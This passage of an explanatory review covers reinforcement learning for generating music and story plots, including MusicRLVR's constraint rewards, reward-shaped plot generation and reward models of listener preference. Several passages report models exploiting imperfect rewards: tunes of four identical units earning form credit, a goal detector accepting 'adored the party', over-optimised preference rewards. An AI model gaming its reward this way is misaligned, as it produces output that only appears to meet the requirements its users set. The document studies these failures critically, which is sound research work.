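At $p = 0.02$, about 85% of groups are tied. Before training, Qwen3-4B satisfied 1.8% of the test requests with three requirements, so it would have learned nothing from most groups for requests like these. Ties almost disappear at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.98$ the share is back to about 85% because nearly every tune succeeds.

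Liu and Tang found that over the first 50 updates, 55.0% of groups tied under the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 30.7% under partial credit. Over the last 50 updates, 82.3% tied under each, mostly because whole groups were succeeding. Partial credit therefore helps most early in training.

The bonus increases the reward for meeting the last remaining requirement. In the example, a tune that met all three requirements would earn 1, which is 0.38 more than the first tune. With a plain average of the credits, the gap would be only 0.12. But if no tune in the group meets every requirement, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.7, and the advantages are practically the same as with a plain average.

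### How far compliance rose

Training consisted of 300 updates on 48 tunes each, 14,400 tunes in all, and took under four hours on three processors. The requests came from a set of 6,000 written by a program, each with one to three requirements. Qwen3-4B had no human-written tunes to imitate and no human ratings, apart from what it had already learned.

The test, MusicConstraintBench, has 2,180 requests in eight sets. A model gets credit for a request only if its tune passes the gate and meets every requirement. The table shows the percentage of requests each model satisfied, by number of requirements.

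| Model | One | Two | Three | Four | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 24.3 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.9 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.0 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 13.7 | 8.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing reward | 97.7 | 66.1 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MusicRLVR | 99.2 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 41.9 | 58.0 |

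The trained model satisfied well over twice as many requests as any of the larger untrained ones. It satisfied 609 requests that all three larger models failed, and failed only 5 that all three satisfied. The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, so it doesn't show how much of this gap a better general model would close.

Some of the improvement was in basic formatting. Before training, about half of Qwen3-4B's tunes in the 300-request Mixed set failed the gate, and afterwards none did. But formatting doesn't explain the larger models' results. Llama-3.1-70B passed the gate on 97% of the same requests but satisfied only 38%. The larger models were good at choosing the key and final note, but bad at tasks that involve counting. None of the untrained models got the metre right more than 38% of the time, the length more than 28%, or the form more than 15%. The trained model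 got these right 82%, 66% and 66% of the time, respectively.

Compliance still fell steeply as the number of requirements grew. Averaged over the eight properties, the trained model met a requirement about 79% of the time. If it met each one independently at that rate, it would meet four together about 39% of the time, close to the actual 41.9%. The small rise from three requirements to four in the table probably reflects a different mix of requests. In a separate test, the model, which had never trained on more than three requirements at once, satisfied 23.0% of requests with five requirements, 16.0% with six and 8.7% with seven.

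The test sets also differ in how much they overlap with the training data. In two of them, every request appears word for word in the training data. Three others share no requests with it, and on those 860 requests the trained model succeeded about 46% of the time, compared with 2% for the same model before training and 11% for MiniMax-M3, the best of the larger models. The model therefore learned much more than how to handle requests it had already seen, but its overall success rate of 58.0% somewhat overstates how well it handles new ones.

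The success rate also depended on how requests were worded. When Liu and Tang rephrased 400 requests without changing the requirements, it fell from 90.0% to 77.7%. On 60 requests written as a user might phrase them, it was 58.3%, compared with 71.7% for the same requirements in the standard wording. Varying the wording during training nearly eliminated the drop from rephrasing but lowered results on the standard wording.

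A program that can check tunes can also filter them, as in the generate-and-test method that Briot and Pachet described. On the Mixed set, the best of 64 attempts by the untrained model succeeded 63.7% of the time. The trained model did better in a single attempt, at 79.7% according to the paper's abstract and 80.7% according to its results table. Liu and Tang also used the filter to produce training examples. They generated the same total of 14,400 tunes, eight for each of 1,800 requests, and fine-tuned the model on the first fully correct tune for each request. Only 773 requests yielded one, and the resulting model satisfied 34.2% of the whole test. Fine-tuning this way makes no use of the difference between a near miss and a complete failure.

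Training on real music before reinforcement learning did not help. Liu and Tang fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-4B on 12,890 examples made from Irish tunes, which brought it to 34.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 42.4%, well below the 58.0% of the model that skipped the fine-tuning. However, with 64 attempts at each Mixed request, the model trained only on Irish tunes found a correct tune 97.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the MusicRLVR model. Reinforcement learning made a correct first attempt much more likely, but there were a few requests that the MusicRLVR model almost never got right.

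### Which parts of the reward mattered

Liu and Tang repeated the training with one part of the method changed each time:

| Change | Requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Partial credit for readable tunes that fail the gate | 53.4% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 54.5% |
| Equal weight for partial credit and bonus | 50.2% |
| No bonus | 55.3% |
| All-or-nothing credit for form | 54.6% |
| Fewer training requests that include form (21%, down from 33%) | 51.8% |

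Every change lowered the result by a statistically significant amount. But those tests compare two finished models on the same requests, and each row comes from a single training run, so they can't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated with different random choices. It may vary a lot. Giving partial credit and the bonus equal weight did worse than using either alone, which is hard to explain if only the reward mattered. Scoring also added noise. When Liu and Tang ran a related model twice on the Mixed set, 17% of the outcomes changed and the total moved from 66.3% to 70.3%.

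Six of the eight test sets had also been used while developing the reward. On the two added afterwards, partial credit beat the all-or-nothing reward by 4 points and 1 point, and neither difference was significant. The benefit of training against the program's checks is far too large to be noise. The evidence for partial credit is weaker, although the count of tied groups gives good reason to expect some benefit.

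Removing the KL penalty made little difference to compliance. Without it, the model scored 79.3% on the Mixed set, almost the same as with the chosen setting of $\beta = 0.04$. A stronger penalty of 0.1 reduced the score to 68.0%. These results fit Lambert's observation that developers often drop the penalty when a program can check the answer. The scores don't show whether the tunes got worse without the penalty.

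Partial credit also created a possible shortcut. A tune made of four identical units has all the repetition that AABA requires and none of the contrast, so it earns 0.7 of the credit for form. In an earlier series of runs, which started from the model fine-tuned on Irish tunes, 15 of 120 tunes in the form test had four identical units under the standard reward. The number rose to 65 or 74 when Liu and Tang changed the weight of the bonus. When they gave such tunes no credit for form, about 76% of the tunes still had four identical units.

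So the reward for the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The starting model probably contributed, since it already wrote four identical units for 26 of 43 ABAB requests. When training started from the original Qwen3-4B instead, the model met the form test's requirements at least 87% of the time under every version of the reward.

### Compliance and musical quality

Liu and Tang ran no listening test. They warn that the likeliest misreading of their results is to take compliance for quality.

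One of the paper's examples met all four of the request's requirements with little more than a repeated pattern. The request was for eight bars of 3/4 that used only eighth and quarter notes and ended on E. The model wrote three bars and repeated them in order until bar eight, where the pattern stopped two thirds of the way through, on an E.

The appendices do include some automatic measures of variety. The table compares them with 299 Irish tunes.

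| Measure | Irish tunes | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes with three or fewer pitches | 0.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 24.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Tunes whose bars are all identical | 0.0% | 5.4% | 6.5% | 18.0% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Tunes in which over half the notes repeat the previous pitch | 0.7% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 40.6% | 52.0% | 1.1% |
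| Distinct bars among the first eight | 82.8% | 44.9% | 38.1% | 45.7% | 50.8% | 61.0% |

Training Qwen3-4B greatly reduced repeated notes and slightly reduced the number of tunes with very few pitches, but the bars became more alike. Some of that repetition was requested, and the figures from before training leave out the many outputs that the program could not read. A fairer comparison uses 332 requests that had no form requirement and for which the model wrote at least eight bars both before and after training. For these requests, the share of distinct bars still fell from 53.0% to 41.0%.

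Most of the monotony was present before training, and the reward did little to discourage it. A tune on three neighbouring notes is unlikely to leave its key or range and has no large leaps, so using few notes is a safe way to meet several requirements at once. Llama-3.1-70B satisfied about a third as many requests as the trained Qwen3-4B, but its tunes were closer to the Irish ones on all four measures.

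The clearest case is the larger Qwen3-8B, whose compliance rose from 6.4% to 53.0% after the same training. But in more than half of the tunes it then produced, most notes repeated the one before. Jaques and colleagues had penalised this fault, but none of the eight checks in MusicRLVR covers it.

Adding a check for each missing quality causes new problems. *SymphonyGen* (He, Nan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded orchestral scores mainly for resembling five pieces of video-game music, as measured by a trained audio model. The average number of instrumental parts playing at once fell from about 15 to 6, so the researchers added a hand-written reward for having more parts. The average rose to nearly 8, but some listeners then found the orchestration "too full".

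## Rewarding plots that approach a chosen event

A program can check a tune's metre by adding up note lengths, but there is no similar calculation for checking whether two characters in a story have fallen in love. To get around this problem, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) simplified both the stories and the goal in *Controllable Neural Story Generation via Reinforcement Learning*. Their system wrote each plot as a sequence of short coded events, and a plot succeeded if it reached an event with a chosen type of verb.

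They wanted to combine the strengths of two older approaches. Planning programs, which search for a chain of actions that leads to a given outcome, produced coherent stories, but somebody had to write out the characters, places and possible actions for every new setting. Neural networks could learn from any collection of stories, but their plots drifted and users couldn't choose an ending.

### From sentences to events

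An event has four parts: the subject of a sentence, its verb, its object, and one other significant word, such as the noun after a preposition. The last two can be empty. A program then replaces each word with a category. For most nouns it takes a broader term from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. For verbs it takes the class in VerbNet, a dictionary that groups verbs with similar grammar and related meanings. The slides of a talk by Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, *Controllable Neural Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, give the example of a sentence in which Simonetta learns of Tito's affections for her:

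| Part | Word | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Simonetta | Person 0 |
| Verb | learns | *learn-14* class |
| Object | none | empty |
| Other word | affections | state |

Perhaps only one film has a Simonetta who learns of Tito's affections, but many have a person who learns of some state, so the categories give a network enough repetition to learn from. They also remove much of the plot. This event no longer includes Tito or the fact that the state is love.

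The stories came from a collection of 42,170 film plot summaries. These proved too varied, so the researchers had a program sort them into 100 groups and kept one group, which looked like soap-opera romances and contained about 34,000 events. They trained an LSTM network to predict each event from the one before it. This network served as the baseline, and reinforcement learning started from its weights.

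### Partial credit for approaching the goal

The simplest reward would give one point to an event with the goal verb and zero to any other event. Under REINFORCE, an event with zero reward does not update the model. With *admire* as the goal, only about one in twenty events in the baseline's plots would have earned a point, and the events that led up to the goal would have received no credit.

*Reward shaping* adds partial credit for progress. Tambwekar and colleagues measured progress by the verbs that tend to come shortly before the goal verb in existing stories. In a plot where one character falls for another, "meet" probably occurs close to that event and "leave" further away. They computed a score for every verb class in advance from the romance plots, as the product of two factors. For a verb $v$ and a goal verb $g$, the first factor is

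$$r_1(v) = \log \sum_{s} \big(l_s - d_s(v,g)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the stories in which $v$ comes before $g$, $l_s$ is the number of events in story $s$, and $d_s(v,g)$ is the number of events between the two verbs.

Suppose two stories, of 8 and 10 events, contain both "meet" and "leave" before the goal. If "meet" is 2 events away from the goal in the first and 3 in the second, its sum is $6 + 7 = 13$, and $r_1 = \log 13 \approx 2.56$. If "leave" is 6 and 8 events away, its sum is $2 + 2 = 4$, and $r_1 = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The closer verb scores higher, as intended. But the formula sums over stories instead of averaging, so it also favours common verbs. If "leave" appeared in twenty stories at the same distances, and "meet" still in only two, "leave" would score higher, with a sum of 40 against 13.

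The second factor is meant to lower the score of verbs that seldom lead to the goal:

$$r_2(v) = \log \frac{k_{v,g}}{N_v}.$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of times the verb $v$ appears in the collection, and $k_{v,g}$ is how many of those times it comes before the goal verb $g$. The final reward is $R(v) = \alpha \, r_1(v)\, r_2(v)$, where $\alpha$ is a normalisation constant.

### A problem with the formula

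Since $k_{v,g}$ can't exceed $N_v$, the fraction is at most 1 and its logarithm is never positive. If "meet" and "leave" both come before the goal half the time, $r_2$ is about −0.69 for each. The products are then −1.78 for "meet" and −0.96 for "leave", so the distance factor gives the higher reward to the verb further from the goal. The frequency factor still works as intended.

Changing the constant $\alpha$ would not fix this. A positive $\alpha$ leaves the order unchanged, while a negative one puts "meet" above "leave" but reverses the effect of frequency, so that a verb that nearly always leads to the goal scores below one that rarely does. Rescaling each factor to between 0 and 1 before multiplying would fix both problems. The paper describes the rewards as normalised across all verbs, which could mean this rescaling, although the equation has only a single constant outside the product.

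Tambwekar and colleagues report two values for the goal *admire*, both positive: 0.8733 for "marry" and 0.1856 for "risk", which appeared with the goal in only one story. Their program must therefore have done more than multiply the printed product by a positive number. But "marry" is so much more frequent that it could score higher than "risk" under several different corrections.

The slides repeat the same formula. The introduction to the published code, *StoryPlot RewardShaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2019), doesn't explain the calculation, so the answer would have to come from the program itself. The follow-up experiment, *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues, 2021), replaces $\alpha$ with one divided by the number of verbs, which is a positive constant, so the problem remains. It is worse there, because sentences that move away from the goal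 receive a reward of zero, which would be more than almost any sentence could receive for moving towards it. The most likely explanation is that both programs rescaled the factors in a way the papers leave out, but anyone who wants to repeat the experiments has to guess how.

### Making the plot move in small steps

Rewarding a network for approaching the goal can teach it to jump there immediately. If it always produced an *admire* event, it would have a perfect success rate but wouldn't generate plots. To prevent this, Tambwekar and colleagues grouped the verbs by reward using Jenks natural breaks, a method that sets boundaries so that the scores within each group are similar. For example, if the current event's verb was in group 3, the next verb had to come from group 4. If the network sampled a verb from another group, the program replaced it. The other three parts of the event could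 be anything.

Training then applied REINFORCE to one pair of events at a time, so each update used only the next event's reward. Unlike the Q-learning networks in the melody experiment, this network does not estimate a choice's future rewards, so all the planning comes from the verb scores and the order of the groups.

The method has no KL penalty or reference model to preserve what the network learned from the summaries. Tambwekar and colleagues expected the network's own event probabilities to keep the plot coherent because they thought an improbable event would produce a smaller update, but a single update is larger for an improbable event. REINFORCE uses the derivative of $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen item. When a network converts scores into probabilities with a softmax, the derivative with respect to the item's score is $1 - p$, which is 0.99 for a verb with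 a probability of 0.01 but only 0.1 for a verb with a probability of 0.9. Ordinary sampling compensates because it seldom picks improbable verbs, but the group rule can force them in. Alabdulkarim and colleagues later observed that replacing the verb can produce odd combinations of subject, verb and object.

### How often the plots reached the goal

For the test, each model continued plots from events that were not in its training data. Generation stopped when the goal verb appeared, when the model ended the story itself, or at 15 events. The paper reports results for *admire*, and the slides add a second goal, *marry*.

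| Goal | Model | Plots that reached it | Average length in events | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *admire* | Baseline | 35.5% | 7.11 | 48.06 |
| *admire* | Reward without groups | 15.8% | 7.32 | 5.73 |
| *admire* | Reward with groups | 94.3% | 4.90 | 7.61 |
| *marry* | Baseline | 39.9% | 6.94 | 48.06 |
| *marry* | Reward without groups | 24.1% | 7.38 | 9.78 |
| *marry* | Reward with groups | 93.4% | 5.76 | 7.05 |

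Averaged over the two goals, the full method succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the baseline and 19.9% for the reward without groups. So the shaped reward alone made the network less likely to reach the goal. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that without the groups, the network rarely came across verbs closer to the goal, so its rewards were usually low.

The form of the reward may also be part of the problem. It gives a reward for each verb that tends to come before the goal but no bonus for the goal itself, so a plot can keep accumulating rewards by staying near the goal. A shaped reward can avoid this by rewarding only the *change* in closeness. If closeness rises from 0.2 to 0.5, falls back to 0.3 and then reaches 1, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7. They add up to 0.8, the same as for going straight from 0.2 to 1.

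The success rates also depend on where the program stopped the plots. It cut each one off at the first goal verb, so a plot "ended" with admiration whether or not anything had been resolved. Under the same stopping rules, only 20.1% of the film summaries held back for testing reached an *admire* event, so even the untrained baseline used these verbs more than the original stories did. The plots from the full method were short as well. They averaged about five events for *admire*, against 7.57 for the film summaries. (The second average must leave out the summaries that never reached the goal. The paper's stated rule of counting those as 15 events would have brought it above 12.)

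*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 48 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely options. Tambwekar and colleagues attribute the fall from 48 to between 5 and 10 to their reward, which is based on verb patterns in the collection. But perplexity is no guide to success at the task, since the model with the lowest perplexity for *admire* reached the goal least often. Perplexity also barely changed when Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained a different network on the same kind of reward. It started at 39.4 and ended at 40.0 for one goal and 39.0 for the other.

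### What readers thought

People can't easily judge a list of codes, so Tambwekar and colleagues trained 26 volunteers to turn events into short sentences, staying close to the event even when a different verb would have made a better story. Two volunteers translated each plot and then agreed on a final version. The researchers used five plots from the full method, five from the baseline and three from the film summaries.

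They recruited 175 readers on Mechanical Turk and removed 25 who got a simple question about soap operas wrong or left the written answers blank. Each reader saw one plot of each kind and rated it from 1 to 5 on nine statements. The reinforcement-learning plots scored significantly higher than the baseline's for a plausible order of events and for following a single plot ($p < 0.05$ for both). The two systems did not differ significantly on the other statements, including those about quality, enjoyment and whether each sentence made sense alongside the ones before and after it. The film summaries scored higher than both systems' plots on most measures.

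The improvement in ordering is consistent with a method that moves verbs towards a goal in steps. But the 150 readers' opinions are precise only for the five plots they were shown, and another five from the same system might have done better or worse. Length could also have helped, since a plot of five events has fewer chances to become incoherent than one of seven. The study did not include the version without groups.

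Tambwekar and colleagues count it as a success that quality and enjoyment did not fall significantly, since the reward covered neither. But the study used so few plots that it could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

### What counts as admiring

They chose *admire* because they thought the class captured the idea of falling in love. In their sample plot, a cousin dies, Alexander insists on a visit and meets a woman, Barbara commiserates with him, and they hug. A gathering then leaves for Hawaii, the community remembers the trip, and some people rob a pack. The plot ends with "They adored the party," which the detector accepts as a success because "adored" is in the *admire* class.

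This can happen because VerbNet describes its *admire-31.2* class as having an emotional reaction to something, without specifying which emotion. The class contains "adore" and "cherish", but also "abhor", "detest", "distrust", "mourn" and "believe", and its subclass contains both "love" and "hate". The slides label the goal of the sample plot "hate/admire". A story in which the heroine comes to loathe her suitor would satisfy the goal as well as one in which she marries him.

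The second goal, marriage, is defined just as loosely. The University of Rochester's *marry-36.2* class includes "divorce", "hug", "kiss" and "pet" as well as "marry". The hug in the sample plot therefore counts as a *marry* event, and if marriage had been the goal, the story would have ended at its fifth sentence.

Part of this would have been easy to prevent. Each event records the category of its object, which is a female person in the event where Alexander meets someone. A detector that required both the subject and the object to be people would have rejected the party. It would still have accepted hatred, because hatred and love belong to the same verb class. It would also have missed a courtship that no single verb expresses, since recognising one requires judging the whole story.

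The result is a good example of a narrow proxy. The reward did not distinguish between parties and people, so the 94% success rate measures how often a class of verb appeared, not how many of the plots contained a romance. The result is not clearly an example of reward hacking, because nothing suggests that training made the network favor parties over people.

### The same reward with a larger language model

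People had to translate the coded events, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues applied the reward to GPT-2, a language model that writes ordinary sentences. They first trained the 117-million-parameter version on 1,102 science-fiction plots. The goals were *admire*, as before, and *discover*, a verb class that includes "find", "guess" and "solve".

In one of their two designs, they trained GPT-2 itself with PPO and a KL penalty, following the method of Ziegler and colleagues. Swapping the verb in a finished sentence tended to produce nonsense, so they changed the reward instead. A sentence received the full reward if its verb was in the same group as the previous verb or in the next group towards the goal, a reduced reward if the verb skipped groups, and no reward if it went backwards.

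The other design left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a much smaller network to choose among its sentences. At each step GPT-2 generated 25 possible next sentences, and the smaller network picked one using Q-learning estimates of future reward. It based these estimates on a *knowledge graph*, a list of facts about the story so far, each linking two things by a relation. During training, it favoured sentences whose verbs were one group closer to the goal, so that the story would be less likely to jump to the end.

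| System | Reached *admire* | Reached *discover* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on plots | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-2 trained further on the reward | 42.0% | 33.5% |
| Chooser without knowledge graph | 72.3% | 96.2% |
| Chooser with knowledge graph | 91.7% | 98.1% |
| Chooser with knowledge graph and reward-trained GPT-2 | 94.7% | 98.7% |

Training GPT-2 on the reward raised its success rate, but it stayed far below the earlier system's 94%. The choosers did far better, but they picked each sentence from 25 candidates, while the first two systems wrote only one. Generating 25 stories with ordinary GPT-2 and keeping one that reached the goal might have matched the choosers without reinforcement learning. If one ordinary GPT-2 story misses the *admire* goal 83.3% of the time, and every opening is equally difficult, then 25 independent stories would all miss it only about 1% of the time, so this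 method would succeed about 99% of the time. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not include this comparison.

The reader study offers some evidence on the separate question of whether the chooser produced better stories than such a filter would. Its 64 participants compared pairs of stories that continued the same opening. The table gives the share who thought each system had the more plausible order of events. The rest called it a tie.

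| Comparison | *admire* | *discover* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained GPT-2 against ordinary GPT-2 | 19% to 32% | 23% to 48% |
| Chooser with graph against ordinary GPT-2 | 61% to 19% | 45% to 23% |
| Chooser with reward-trained GPT-2 against chooser with ordinary GPT-2 | 10% to 45% | 16% to 56% |

The reward-trained GPT-2 reached the goal about twice as often as ordinary GPT-2, but readers found its stories less plausible. They also rated its grammar lower and preferred it only for avoiding repetition. The combined system had the highest success rate for both goals, yet readers clearly preferred the chooser that worked with ordinary GPT-2. Training used a KL penalty throughout, but this did not prevent the decline in quality.

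The chooser's advantage over ordinary GPT-2 is harder to interpret. For the *admire* goal, readers preferred the grammar of the chooser's stories by 58% to 13%, even though the same language model had written all the sentences. The program discarded incomplete suggestions before the chooser saw them, and the chooser's successful stories averaged about five sentences, while ordinary GPT-2 often continued to the length limit. These differences probably also explain some of the preference for the chooser's plots. All the comparisons also used openings from which every system except ordinary GPT-2 had reached the goal.

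The *admire* class includes the verb "believe", and the detector ignores "not", so a story can reach the goal even when its characters disbelieve someone. In the published examples, the chooser without a knowledge graph reached it in four sentences, and in the last one neither Alex nor Cameron believes a woman. In the story from the chooser with a graph, a man "believes that Blake will survive." The reward-trained GPT-2 finished with two characters who have trouble believing a story, and the combined system reached the goal with the word "Trusted".

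## Rewarding music with a model of listeners' ratings

Most people can say which of two recordings they prefer, even if they can't explain the choice. With a reward model trained on many such judgements, reinforcement learning can optimize music for enjoyment without anyone defining enjoyment in rules. But the quality of the judgements limits how accurate the model's predictions can be.

### Turning opinions into a score

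Some researchers ask listeners to rate each clip, for example from 1 to 10, and train a network to predict the average rating from the audio. Two listeners who like a clip equally may still give it different ratings, which adds noise. Other researchers avoid this problem by asking listeners which of two clips is better.

A comparison doesn't produce a number, so the reward model needs a way to get from choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each clip a score $s$ and assumes that

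$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network that computes the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

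This kind of score reflects how many people share a preference, not how strongly they hold it. If 60 out of 100 listeners love clip A and the other 40 slightly prefer clip B, the best-fitting gap between the two clips' scores is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.4. If 95 listeners find A slightly better and the other 5 prefer B, the gap is about 2.9. A policy trained on the score therefore earns more reward for music that nearly everyone mildly prefers than for music that divides listeners.

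### Comparisons from 300,000 pairs of clips

The first large experiment of this kind used MusicLM, a Google system that generates recorded music from a written description. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) put MusicLM on a public website, where each description produced two 20-second clips and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers kept only the choices of users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons.

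The reward model trained on these choices predicted the user's preference 60% of the time on comparisons it had not seen. That is not much better than guessing, but it may be close to what is possible, since team members who judged 156 of the comparisons also agreed with the users 60% of the time.

Cideron and colleagues built two other rewards. The first measured how well the audio matched the description, using a network trained to recognise which texts and recordings belong together. The second predicted the scores from 1 to 5 that people gave for sound quality when told to ignore the music itself. They then trained MusicLM with REINFORCE and a KL penalty. Raters with experience of many musical styles compared the results on 101 descriptions, with three ratings for each.

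| Model | Reward | Preferred to MusicLM, without ties | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | None | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Text match and sound quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | Users' preferences | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | Text match and sound quality, then users' preferences | 87% | 3.82 |

All three kinds of training clearly helped. More surprisingly, MusicRL-R, whose reward included no judgement of the music, did as well as the model trained on users' preferences. This may be because Cideron and colleagues asked raters to consider the match to the text, the sound quality and the overall appeal, and the first two were what MusicRL-R had trained on.

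The website's users seem to have cared about things other than text match and sound quality. They preferred the clip with the better text match only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the better sound quality 53.3% of the time. A reward model that received only three to five seconds of audio predicted their preferences correctly 56% of the time, compared with 60% for the full version. Sound quality is usually obvious within a few seconds, so the difference suggests that users were also responding to how the music developed.

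Training against the users' preferences raised the average predicted score from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3 gives about a 95% chance that people will choose the trained model's clip, but the raters chose it 74% of the time. The test is imperfect because the raters were not the website's users and heard a version from partway through training, whose score may have been lower. Still, over-optimisation would also make the observed rate lower than the predicted one.

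Cideron and colleagues also estimated that training began to over-optimise the preference reward in under 2,000 updates, while the other two rewards took around 10,000 updates to optimise. Training too long on users' preferences sharply reduced the text match, and training too long on sound quality alone lowered the predicted user preference. The researchers decided when to stop each run by checking all three scores and listening to the output.

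### Rewarding resemblance to existing music

Few research groups have a product that can collect 300,000 comparisons. An easier approach is to reward music for resembling pieces that people already value.

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *RL-Duet*, used reinforcement learning to train a network that accompanies a melody live. They objected to hand-written rules because no list is complete and because rules can conflict, as when some penalise flat melodies and others encourage repetition. They instead rewarded each note with the average probability that six networks trained on 327 Bach chorales gave it. Some of these networks used both parts as context, one used only the accompaniment, and one used only the melody. Jiang and colleagues used six because a single network might give a high probability to a dull passage, and they hoped that the six would not all make the same mistake. They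 still kept one rule from Jaques and colleagues, a penalty for repeating a note too often.

In the listening test, 125 people cast 2,000 votes on eight-second excerpts. The trained accompaniment received 58.4% of the votes against one from a network that had only learned to predict notes, a modest improvement. Jiang and colleagues had also trained a version on many of Sequence Tutor's rules, with the original weights, but they left it out of the test because some of its output was obviously bad. They suspected that the weights did not suit the new setting, which is plausible because Jaques and colleagues had chosen them by listening to their own system.

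Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NotaGen*, scored whole pieces of classical sheet music. They used CLaMP 2, a network that converts a piece into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pieces. A prompt names a period, a composer and a type of ensemble. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the embeddings of real pieces that fit it, giving $\bar z$, and scored a generated piece with embedding $z$ by cosine similarity:

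$$c = \frac{z \cdot \bar z}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert \bar z \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues used the top tenth of the generated pieces as preferred examples and the bottom tenth as rejected ones. They then trained on pairs of these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each output's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

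$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant. The probability that the preferred piece $y_w$ beats the rejected piece $y_l$ then depends only on

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

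and training adjusts the policy directly to increase this difference. The difference also grows if both pieces become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Wang and colleagues found that the preferred pieces were indeed becoming less probable and that the output was getting worse. They added a penalty for any preferred piece whose probability fell below its value in the reference model.

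NotaGen did better than earlier models in listening tests against human compositions. But the tests evaluated the whole system, including its initial training on 1.6 million musical scores, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

The reward also favours typical music. A piece scores highest when its embedding matches the average embedding of real pieces, so originality doesn't raise the score, and a close copy of a real piece may score very high. Wang and colleagues mention removing copies before training as an option.

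### Training a piano model on predicted enjoyment

A third option is to use a rating model that someone else has trained. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) used Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, which was trained on human ratings of ten-second clips. It predicts ratings of audio on four ten-point scales: production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. The researchers chose content enjoyment as the reward because they thought it suited a music generator best. Meta's definition of content enjoyment includes emotional impact and artistic skill.

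Their policy was a small piano model trained on files from a collection of about 217,000. It wrote MIDI, which contains no sound, so a synthesiser had to play each piece before Audiobox could score it. One iteration of training went as follows:

1. A program created eight prompts, each with a random metre and tempo.
2. The policy wrote eight pieces for each prompt.
3. The synthesiser turned the pieces into audio, using samples of a Yamaha grand piano.
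4. Audiobox predicted the enjoyment rating of ten seconds of each piece.
5. GRPO raised the probability of pieces that scored above the average for their prompt.

The main run had 200 iterations, or 12,800 pieces, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$. It took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

Training raised predicted enjoyment and the three ratings that were not part of the reward. Jonason and colleagues also compared 1,000 pieces from before and after training. Some of the original model's pieces had very few notes, or had whole beats in which no note began. After training, most pieces had around 70 notes, and beats without a new note had almost disappeared. More notes sounded together, and the pieces covered a wider range of pitches, with more low notes. The playing was quieter on average but varied more in volume, whereas many of the original pieces had stayed at one volume throughout.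 The trained model also used somewhat more notes from outside a single scale, which Sequence Tutor's rules would have penalised.

For the listening study, the researchers recruited 14 people from a university computer science department and asked each to rate 30 excerpts of about ten seconds on a scale of 1 to 10. Half the excerpts came from each model, and listeners did not know which was which. The researchers removed eight ratings linked to prompts for which the original model had produced silence, leaving 399. The original model averaged about 4.1, and the trained one scored 1.22 points higher ($p = 0.002$, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83). The improvement does not depend on the silent pieces, since leaving them out probably helped the original model.

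The study is small, and all the listeners came from one department, but it is reasonable evidence that training made the excerpts more enjoyable. The improvement probably has simple causes, since the changes Jonason and colleagues noticed most when they listened to the pieces were fewer pauses and more variation in volume. As in the Sequence Tutor experiment, the original model had obvious faults, and the researchers did not test whether discarding the emptiest pieces would have worked nearly as well.

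### What predicted enjoyment leaves out

Audiobox can only score ten seconds at a time, so it cannot reward a theme that returns after a minute. The listening study could not reveal this weakness because its excerpts were also about ten seconds long. According to Jonason and colleagues, Meta has not disclosed where the raters came from, how much musical training they had or what music they heard. Audiobox also predicts an average rating, which hides any disagreement between listeners.

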